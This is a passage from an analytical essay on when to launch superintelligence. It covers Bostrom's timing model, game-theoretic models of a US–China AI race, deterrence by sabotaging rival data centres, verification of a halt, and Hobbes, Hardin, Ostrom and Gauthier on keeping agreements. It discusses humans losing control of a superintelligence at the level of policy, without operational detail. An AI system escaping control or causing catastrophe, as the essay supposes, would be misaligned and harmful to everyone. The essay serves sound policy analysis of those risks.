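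People whose lives are hard now have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom concludes that the poor and the miserable should also want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, so their age gives them no reason to be more patient. A policy that gave extra weight to the interests of the worst off would therefore tend to bring the launch forward.

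This result is uncomfortable for supporters of a halt, many of whom are healthy and live in rich countries. But it depends on the benefits reaching the poor. Suppose a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left everyone else with 40. Average life expectancy would rise to 176 years and the cutoff would still be about 77%, even though nine people in ten would have accepted a risk of death and gained nothing.

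Bostrom rejects the view that a life of about 70 years is complete and that further years add little. If that were true, the best date to launch superintelligence would be much later, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose most of their lives. He argues that superintelligence might remove the reasons people have for not wanting to live longer, such as pain, loneliness and dependence. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

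Old and young people also care about each other. An old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, and he may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's strongest critics object more to his premise than to his arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds it alarming that Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of future people, now counts only those alive today. He also complains that the model measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want, and he notes that Bostrom does not discuss whether people consent to the risk. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

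Haggstrom's claim about most people is a guess. But if he is right, a launch at a 20% risk wouldn't serve their interests as they see them, and anyone who went ahead would be overriding their judgement for their own good.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for family works in both directions, because people also want their parents to live. He said the wish for the world to go on belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for later.

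The first reply is reasonable, but the second leaves a gap in the argument. The wish for humanity to survive is a wish of people now alive, and hardly anyone has an opposite wish to cancel it. To test how much difference this could make, one reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and used that sacrifice to lengthen the delay. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to just over 1,000. So even a fairly weak concern for the future can reverse the advice to hurry, as long as safety keeps improving.

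Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, and anyone who cares at all about future people should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

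Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the years are distributed, which some people care about even when everyone had an equal chance. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop. These are good reasons not to treat the model as a moral verdict, but they don't fully answer the objection, because his more elaborate models still add up expected benefits to individuals and give no separate weight to whether anyone is left.

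Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. With the simple model's numbers, people in 1500 should have accepted a 96% chance of ending the human race for a 4% chance of an elixir that let them live 1,400 years, and nobody born since would have had any say in the decision.

The assumption that success brings a very long life may also be wrong. If success added only 20 years, and the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would be nearly 11 years, even with the model's exaggerated death rate. The calculation also assumes that a launch ends in either success or death. A reader pointed out that superintelligence might instead let a few powerful people dominate everyone else permanently, which could be worse than dying. Any real chance of that makes an early launch less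 attractive.

Other routes to a longer life would also weaken the case for hurrying. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, where the starting risk is 50%, a medical breakthrough that cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old would lengthen the best pause to 6.3 years. Several readers complained that Bostrom didn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, or consider freezing people's bodies so that later doctors might revive them. He agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer, but observed that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and that few people choose to be frozen.

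Bostrom says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause might move development to less careful countries, strengthen military projects or become a permanent ban. He also told his critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and sees it as part of a more plausible moral outlook. Haggstrom calls the paper's statement that it covers only one perspective a "deniability clause", and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Philosophers normally work out what a single premise implies, but Bostrom also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence. The analogy is appropriate only if the interests of future people don't count.

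### When future people count

On an impersonal view, extinction would also mean the loss of every later generation. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile on this view if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future. One percentage point of extinction risk carries the same expected loss, while a delay of a decade would lose a negligible share.

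In the same kind of timing model, if all that matters is whether humanity reaches a long and good future, an individual's death during the wait is no longer a reason to hurry. The remaining reason is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best policy is then to launch when AI risk has fallen to about 1%, after 29 years, instead of 19%, after eight months.

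The speed of safety progress determines how much this disagreement matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.3 years for people now alive and 2.7 years for humanity's survival, so a single short pause would be close to the best for both. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people now alive do best by launching at once, but humanity's chances of survival are best after a delay of 79 years, and few people now alive would live that long.

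Self-interest and morality diverge most when safety improves slowly, when success would greatly lengthen the lives of people now alive, and when those people are likely to die soon without it. They also diverge more as future people are given more weight, and less as other dangers to humanity's survival grow, because those dangers are a reason to hurry even from an impersonal point of view. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 95% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year has a purely selfish reason to wait more than 15 years. At 5%, there is no selfish reason to wait at all in Bostrom's basic model, so a person would support a long halt only if they cared about future people or about the wishes of those who refuse the gamble.

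## When restraint is in each state's own interest

Bostrom's calculations treat the launch of superintelligence as a single decision for everyone alive. Rival states would decide separately, and each would have to consider what happens if it waits and the other doesn't. This changes the argument from self-interest. A state that stops may be no safer, because its rival may build the same dangerous system, and it may also end up at the mercy of a rival that succeeds. The model with two thresholds left out both effects, because it assumed that each actor lowered the total risk by holding back and that none suffered from another's success.

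Opponents of a halt often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing even though both would prefer a halt. Their critics think it is closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. A halt in a prisoner's dilemma lasts only if something deters cheating, but in an assurance game each side needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back.

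### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* builds both games from the same few quantities. Two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If neither races, nothing changes. If only one races, that state finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first system built affects the outcome, and either its maker controls it and wins, or it causes a catastrophe for both states.

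Suppose that a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, and that a catastrophe is worth −90 to each. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a state that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. The result is a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first):

| Risk of 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

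Raising the risk to 15% and leaving everything else alone produces an assurance game:

| Risk of 15% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −22, −5 |
| A races | −5, −22 | −13.5, −13.5 |

At a 15% risk, every payoff from racing is lower, but the game changes because the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to −5, below the 0 that each state gets if both hold back. A state that trusted its rival to stop wouldn't cheat, even if it could do so undetected, because it would endanger itself.

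In general, racing alone is a bad bet when the probability of catastrophe times its harm exceeds the probability of success times the value of winning. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing is a bad bet at any risk above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

How bad losing would be doesn't affect this condition, since a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But it does affect how much a state needs to trust its rival. With the numbers in the 15% table, a state should hold back if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will too. If losing were three times as bad, it would need to be 77% confident. If the risk were 30% instead of 15%, 26% confidence would be enough.

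### The first race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that this goes well. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

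If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the level of hostility between teams, or full safety if that exceeds 1. When μ is 1 and two teams are as hostile as possible, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Two teams half as hostile choose full safety, and there is no disaster.

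The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up as much caution as it must to stay ahead.

In this model, disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. This assumption helps explain why hostile teams take such large risks, but it is a strange one to make about a disaster that could kill everyone. The teams also can't agree to stop, since they can choose only how careful to be.

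In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack first. A system able to defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Because these risks lower the value of racing even for the winner, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

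A state that fears extinction might still race to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice. Convincing American leaders that the chance of China going ahead is below 10% would be enough to change this decision, without having to persuade them to care about humanity.

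Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar but more guarded conclusion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. Acceleration is the better choice when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. Otherwise, cooperation becomes more stable, but both countries may still accelerate. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root also finds that cumulative catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

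### Danger from haste or from the technology

The argument for an assurance game holds only if cheating on a halt would be about as dangerous as racing openly, which may be false. If the danger comes mainly from haste, a state whose rival had stopped could proceed more slowly and safely. Suppose a race between two states carries a 15% risk but a lone developer faces a 5% risk. Racing alone is then worth 5 again, and the game is once more a prisoner's dilemma.

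In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build up a lead so that it could use part of it for safety, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts. A lead helps much less if superintelligence is dangerous no matter how slowly anyone builds it.

A state that cheated might also be careless, because secrecy and fear of discovery would push it to finish quickly. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress is likely to produce a decisive military advantage, and that such progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. The case for an assurance game depends heavily on how much of the risk would remain without a race, which none of these arguments establishes.

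### When a pause pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest favoured a moratorium. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That is a reason to check the assumptions closely, which readers can do because the paper includes its formulas.

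Each of two states either pauses or races. A state that pauses takes no risk. A state that races gets ahead faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The figure is a judgement based on surveys in which median estimates of extinction were around 5% and estimates of broader disasters were higher. Four other quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the two states are level.
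- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same scale. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the less capable state finishes first.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses therefore raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

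Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If the rival races, it does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Together, these conditions can produce four outcomes. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe seems small enough, and both pause if it seems large enough. In between, they may pause only if each trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The table applies the formulas to four cases and gives the values of C that lead to each outcome.

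| Case | Both race | Pause only with trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Same, but W = 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Same as the first, but σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Same as the first, but the leader has an 88% chance | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

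When W is 1, a C of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below losing as losing is below winning. A government that sees the two gaps as equal has a C of 1, and two such governments would race if they were level and σ was 0.1. Almost any government that thinks extinction is much worse than defeat would be willing to pause if it trusted its rival. Few would pause without trust, because catastrophe would have to be about nine times as far below losing as losing is below winning.

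Pausing is more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, because a state has less to gain by cheating and less to fear from another state's cheating. More uncertainty (σ) has the same effect, because rushing has less influence on who wins. In the equations, σ measures the role of luck. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their equations always produce a winner.

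The capability gap has a more complicated effect. Trust matters most when the states are nearly equal in capability. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the range in which trust makes the difference disappears once the leader's chance of winning exceeds about 79%. A leader that far ahead can be cautious even if the laggard races. If a leader with an 88% chance of winning paused while the laggard raced, it would still win 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe would be under 6% instead of 15%. The laggard has the opposite incentive, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It will be deterred only if it puts the harm from a catastrophe at 3.6 or more.

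In the model, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed, so a pause depends more on trust when racing is riskier. If racing carries a 5% risk, two evenly matched states will pause with trust once C exceeds 2.9, and without it once C exceeds 5.2. At a 30% risk, the thresholds are 0.6 with trust and 21 without it.

The result is also less about a moratorium than the paper's title suggests. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in their equations a state that pauses can still win. If both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. So the model compares careful development with reckless development. It doesn't show that states would accept a long halt in which nobody gets superintelligence, or that one would stop completely while the other went ahead. In the model behind the two payoff tables, where holding back means not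 building at all, stopping alone never pays unless catastrophe is certain. (The essay's author notes that it could pay if the second system to arrive could also cause a catastrophe.)

The paper shows that, for many values of C, even states that care only about themselves would not gain by breaking a moratorium. Critics are therefore wrong to say that a moratorium must fail because each state would gain by breaking it. It doesn't follow that a moratorium is rational now. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls whether the conditions currently hold "a separate question".

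### What winning is worth

The winner's advantage depends on whether the first state to build advanced AI could dominate the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people exaggerate this advantage. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, but their reasoning applies equally to superintelligence.

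They point out that dominance may require a large lead, not just arriving first. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15, but perhaps not a country whose AI is at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep. Rivals can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, which is cheaper than making the original advance. They can also steal the model itself. AI companies were generally believed in 2025 to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, and only level 5 would stop the best-equipped states. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture even if an AI designs them quickly.

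An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could produce a large lead anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate others.

They adjust a payoff table in three steps to show how their arguments change the game. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

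| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Even if a mutual race becomes more dangerous, each state is still tempted to cheat, because racing alone remains its best outcome. That temptation disappears only when winning is worth less, and the game becomes an assurance game when cooperation is worth more. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that winning is overrated, which is the claim they hold most tentatively. They call the chance of gaining a decisive lead an open question.

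States could also make losing less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think this policy deserves to be weighed against others, but don't claim it is the best one. In their view, it would benefit the United States itself, because a frightened rival might start a war. In the 15% payoff table, reducing the loser's loss from 10 to 2 lowers the confidence a state needs from 63% to about 50%. But it is hard for today's government to make a promise that will remain believable after the country has become far more powerful and has different leaders.

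### Threats of sabotage

States could also deter a race by threatening to wreck any project that might win it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence would expect its rivals to respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. The authors say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

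Such threats lower the value of racing while the other state halts. In the 5% payoff table, a state that cheats on a halt expects to gain 5. If its rival had an even chance of destroying the project first, and the cheat would lose 6 if that happened, the cheat would instead expect to lose 0.5. Deterrence could therefore support a halt even when the risk of catastrophe is too low to do so on its own.

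Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but see several weaknesses. States would protect their projects better, perhaps with AI that fixes security flaws, and if sabotage stopped working, the only threat left would be a missile strike. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous system was inside. Better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving nothing obvious to attack. And the threat deters only governments that believe their rivals would carry it out.

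Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would risk war with a nuclear power to stop research that looked harmless. They think either might do so if it saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If they are right, deterrence would be weakest early on, when a halt would be easiest to arrange, and most dangerous near the end.

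Deterrence also fits poorly with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that winning the race is overrated. A government has little reason to bomb a data centre if the system inside won't give its rival much of an advantage, so the threat of sabotage becomes less credible the more persuasive their argument is.

### Beliefs, leaders and verification

States act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures that asked for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, and all of it predates 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent statement by Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which presents AI as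 a contest.

In the model, C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Most polls ask instead how likely or how worrying a catastrophe is, so worry about AI doesn't necessarily mean that C is high. A government could take the danger seriously and still consider defeat almost as bad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

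Beliefs about the rival matter just as much. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence, and that American companies with an interest in the matter have promoted the idea that it is. If they are right, an American race could provoke the Chinese one it was supposed to win. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, and some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investment of more than $53 billion. (Dung is a co-author of three of the papers discussed here: Rendall and colleagues', Roussel and colleagues' and *Against racing to AGI*. Where those three agree, they don't confirm one another independently.)

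The people who decide may also want different things from the people they represent, so two states' leaders may face a prisoner's dilemma even when their populations seem to face an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could take over the country that built it. That would harm its citizens, but an ambitious leader might want it. Elections can also make leaders care more about the next few years than about a later catastrophe. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for some leaders, fast development could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. This is Bostrom's calculation again, with the old making the decision.

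Even leaders who want to hold back need evidence that the other side is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman think states can get this evidence, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They also argue that verification can be far from perfect, since a state needs less confidence that its rival is complying when a race would be more dangerous. But they accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such projects harder to find. Inspection may also reveal secrets, including how close the two sides are in capability, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge makes a race more dangerous if the agreement collapses.

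Since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share what they learn about safety even without a treaty. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make a race less deadly, but it could make a halt harder to maintain. If it cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the payoffs would change from the assurance game back to the prisoner's dilemma, and each state would be tempted to start a race.

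If the risk of catastrophe were low enough, the two rivals might not want a halt, just as the five actors in the earlier model didn't want one once their gain passed the joint threshold. For example, if the risk were 1% and losing the race left a state only 2 worse off, each state would expect to gain about 3 from racing.

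## What keeps agreements when cheating pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the race with a 5% risk of catastrophe, self-interest gives everyone a reason to sign an agreement and a reason to break it once nobody is looking. Philosophers discussed this problem long before game theorists named it. Some of their answers change the situation so that cheating no longer benefits anyone, while others change the people so that they keep the agreement even when cheating would benefit them.

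### Hobbes and the power to punish

Thomas Hobbes set out the problem in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Foole" who accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but asks why someone who cares only about his own good should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. The Foole thinks the case for breaking it is strongest when the prize would put him beyond other people's power, as when someone wins a kingdom by unjust violence. A race for a decisive technology fits this description well, since a state that won by cheating might have nothing to fear from the states it had cheated.

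Hobbes replies that an act likely to destroy the person who does it is unreasonable, even if luck turns it to his advantage. He argues that breaking covenants is such an act, because nobody can survive alone. An earlier chapter of *Leviathan* explains that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everyone therefore needs allies. A man who declares that it is reasonable to deceive his allies can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes also says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and that if he does win it, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

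This argument works well against someone who cheats openly or often. But a silent Foole who breaks one agreement in a hidden laboratory may go undetected. Hobbes could rightly answer that the Foole is still staking his life on not being found out, but that gamble can be worth taking if the odds are good enough. The threat of losing allies also does not deter someone who will no longer need them. Against the would-be king, Hobbes therefore relies on the factual claim that attempts to seize the throne usually fail. The equivalent claim about AI is that winning the race would not bring dominance, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find plausible but unproven.

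Hobbes did not expect this reply to keep the peace by itself. He applies it only where one party has already done its part, or where some power can make the other do so. In his view, promises do not bind people who have no security against each other. Before anyone can speak of justice, there must be a "coercive power" that compels everyone equally to keep their covenants, by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking them.

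The less likely cheats are to be caught, the more severe the punishment must be. In the earlier model with five actors, when going ahead is worth 6, an actor gains 4 by cheating on a halt. To deter it, the punishment must exceed 8 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 40 if they catch one in ten. Between states, a punishment that severe might mean war, and a state considering cheating may doubt that the others would start one.

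No power above states can punish them as a king punishes subjects. Hobbes knew this and described sovereigns as permanently armed against one another. He thought this less miserable than a war between individuals, because subjects could keep working. That is little comfort if one sovereign's project could kill everyone. A world government strong enough to punish the United States and China could enforce a halt, but nobody could enforce anything against that government.

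### Governing a commons

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin, opens with a recent argument by two scientists that the nuclear arms race had no technical solution. Hardin then describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the people affected. People already accept compulsory taxes in this way, because they know that unscrupulous people would avoid paying voluntary ones.

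Hardin, whose main concern was population growth, rejected appeals to conscience. He argued that people who respond to a plea for smaller families will have fewer descendants than those who ignore it, and that conscience will gradually disappear if children tend to inherit their parents' attitude. The encyclopaedia article *Tragedy of the commons* summarises his point as saying that relying on conscience favours free-riders over altruists. To the complaint that coercion takes away freedom, he replied with Hegel's maxim that "freedom is the recognition of necessity".

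The selection argument is doubtful as biology, since nobody knows how far conscience is inherited, and any effect would take many generations. It is more convincing for companies. Suppose careful and careless developers start with equal shares of a market, and the careful ones grow by 20% a year and the careless ones by 50%. After five years the careful developers have only about a quarter of the market, even if none of them has become less careful. States rarely disappear in this way, but a leader who gives up a national advantage may lose office to a rival who promises to regain it.

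The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many real commons had not ended in tragedy. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where for centuries no villager could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the fine. Fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing sites and moved along one site each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Spanish farmers who shared an irrigation canal could easily enforce its timetable because the next farmer in line was there waiting for the water. Hardin later admitted that he should have called his subject the unmanaged commons.

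Ostrom's villagers still used coercion, but they had agreed on it themselves. They watched one another and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. Her cases count against Hobbes's view that only a ruler can enforce an agreement, but they don't support the idea that goodwill can replace monitoring and penalties.

Rival states have some of the advantages of Ostrom's villagers. There are few of them, they deal with one another year after year, and their intelligence services watch one another. But Ostrom chose to study small resources within a single country, each used by between 50 and 15,000 people, and national courts stood behind many of the local rules. Also, no herdsman could win the whole pasture by putting one extra cow on it. Light penalties for first offences make sense when damage is slow and reversible. A treaty could punish a first undeclared shipment of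 AI chips lightly, but a fine would be useless once a secret project had produced a superintelligence. Ostrom's methods therefore suit the early stages of a halt, when a violation can still be small.

### Gauthier's argument for becoming trustworthy

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people can keep agreements without a ruler. Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006) says that Hobbes gave the Foole a political answer, while Gauthier wanted to give him a moral one. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) notes that Gauthier was concerned with situations where no outcome is both an equilibrium and optimal. At an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. An outcome is optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cheating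 is the only equilibrium, but everyone would prefer mutual cooperation.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps fair bargains with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could safely cheat, and protects herself against everyone else. Gauthier argues that it is in your interest to become a constrained maximiser, because other constrained maximisers will then cooperate with you.

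This works only if people can tell what others are like. In his early version, Gauthier assumed that they always could, as Derek Parfit pointed out to him. In the book, people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their character fairly well but sometimes get it wrong.

To find out when it pays to be a constrained maximiser, set the value of cheating an honest partner at 1 and the value of being cheated at 0. Five other quantities matter:

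- u″ is the value to each party when both keep the bargain.
- u′ is the lower value to each when neither does.
- r is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him, while he recognises and cheats her.

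Someone who never cooperated and never met a victim would get u′. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ on top of this if she meets someone like herself and they recognise each other, which has a probability of rp. She loses u′ if she meets a cheat who fools her, which has a probability of (1 − r)q. She can therefore expect

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser also starts from u′, and gains 1 − u′ if he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her. He can expect

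u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Subtracting u′ from both expressions and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) shows that the constrained maximiser does better when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The left side measures how well people can recognise one another. The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating an honest partner with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the danger of being cheated, which grows as honest people become rarer.

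If u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so p must be more than three times q. If honest people recognise each other 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and cheats fool them 10% of the time (q = 0.1), a constrained maximiser can expect 0.42 and a straightforward one 0.37. If cheats fool them 20% of the time (q = 0.2), both can expect 0.40, so honesty has no advantage.

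The table shows what p/q must exceed for different values of r. The last column uses the payoffs from the race with a 5% risk, which become u′ = 0.5 and u″ = 0.74 on Gauthier's scale. With only two states, r can stand for the chance that the rival is the kind of state that keeps its bargains.

| Proportion of constrained maximisers, r | Gauthier's condition, u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3 | The race with a 5% risk |
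|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 5 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 11 | 21 |

A state that thought its rival only 10% likely to be trustworthy would therefore need to detect a dishonest rival more than 95% of the time, even if it always recognised an honest one. Inspection could help by making honest states easier to recognise and dishonest ones easier to expose. Gauthier's moral answer would then depend on inspectors, as Hobbes's political answer does, although nobody would need to punish a state that failed inspection, since the others would just stop holding back for its benefit.

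Gauthier's calculation treats r as fixed, as though everyone else's character were already settled. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds the argument defective. He suggests that it may apply only to one person entering a population of rule-followers who don't choose rationally. If everyone is choosing at once, r depends on what they choose. For example, when p/q is 5, the second column of the table shows that becoming trustworthy benefits someone only if more than a quarter of the others already are. Below that level, cheats do better and honest people have a reason to stop being honest. Choosing whether to be trustworthy is then itself an assurance game. Gauthier seems to have moved towards this view, since Uzan-Milofsky reports that he later took the assurance game, rather than the prisoner's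 dilemma, as the problem a theory of cooperation has to solve.

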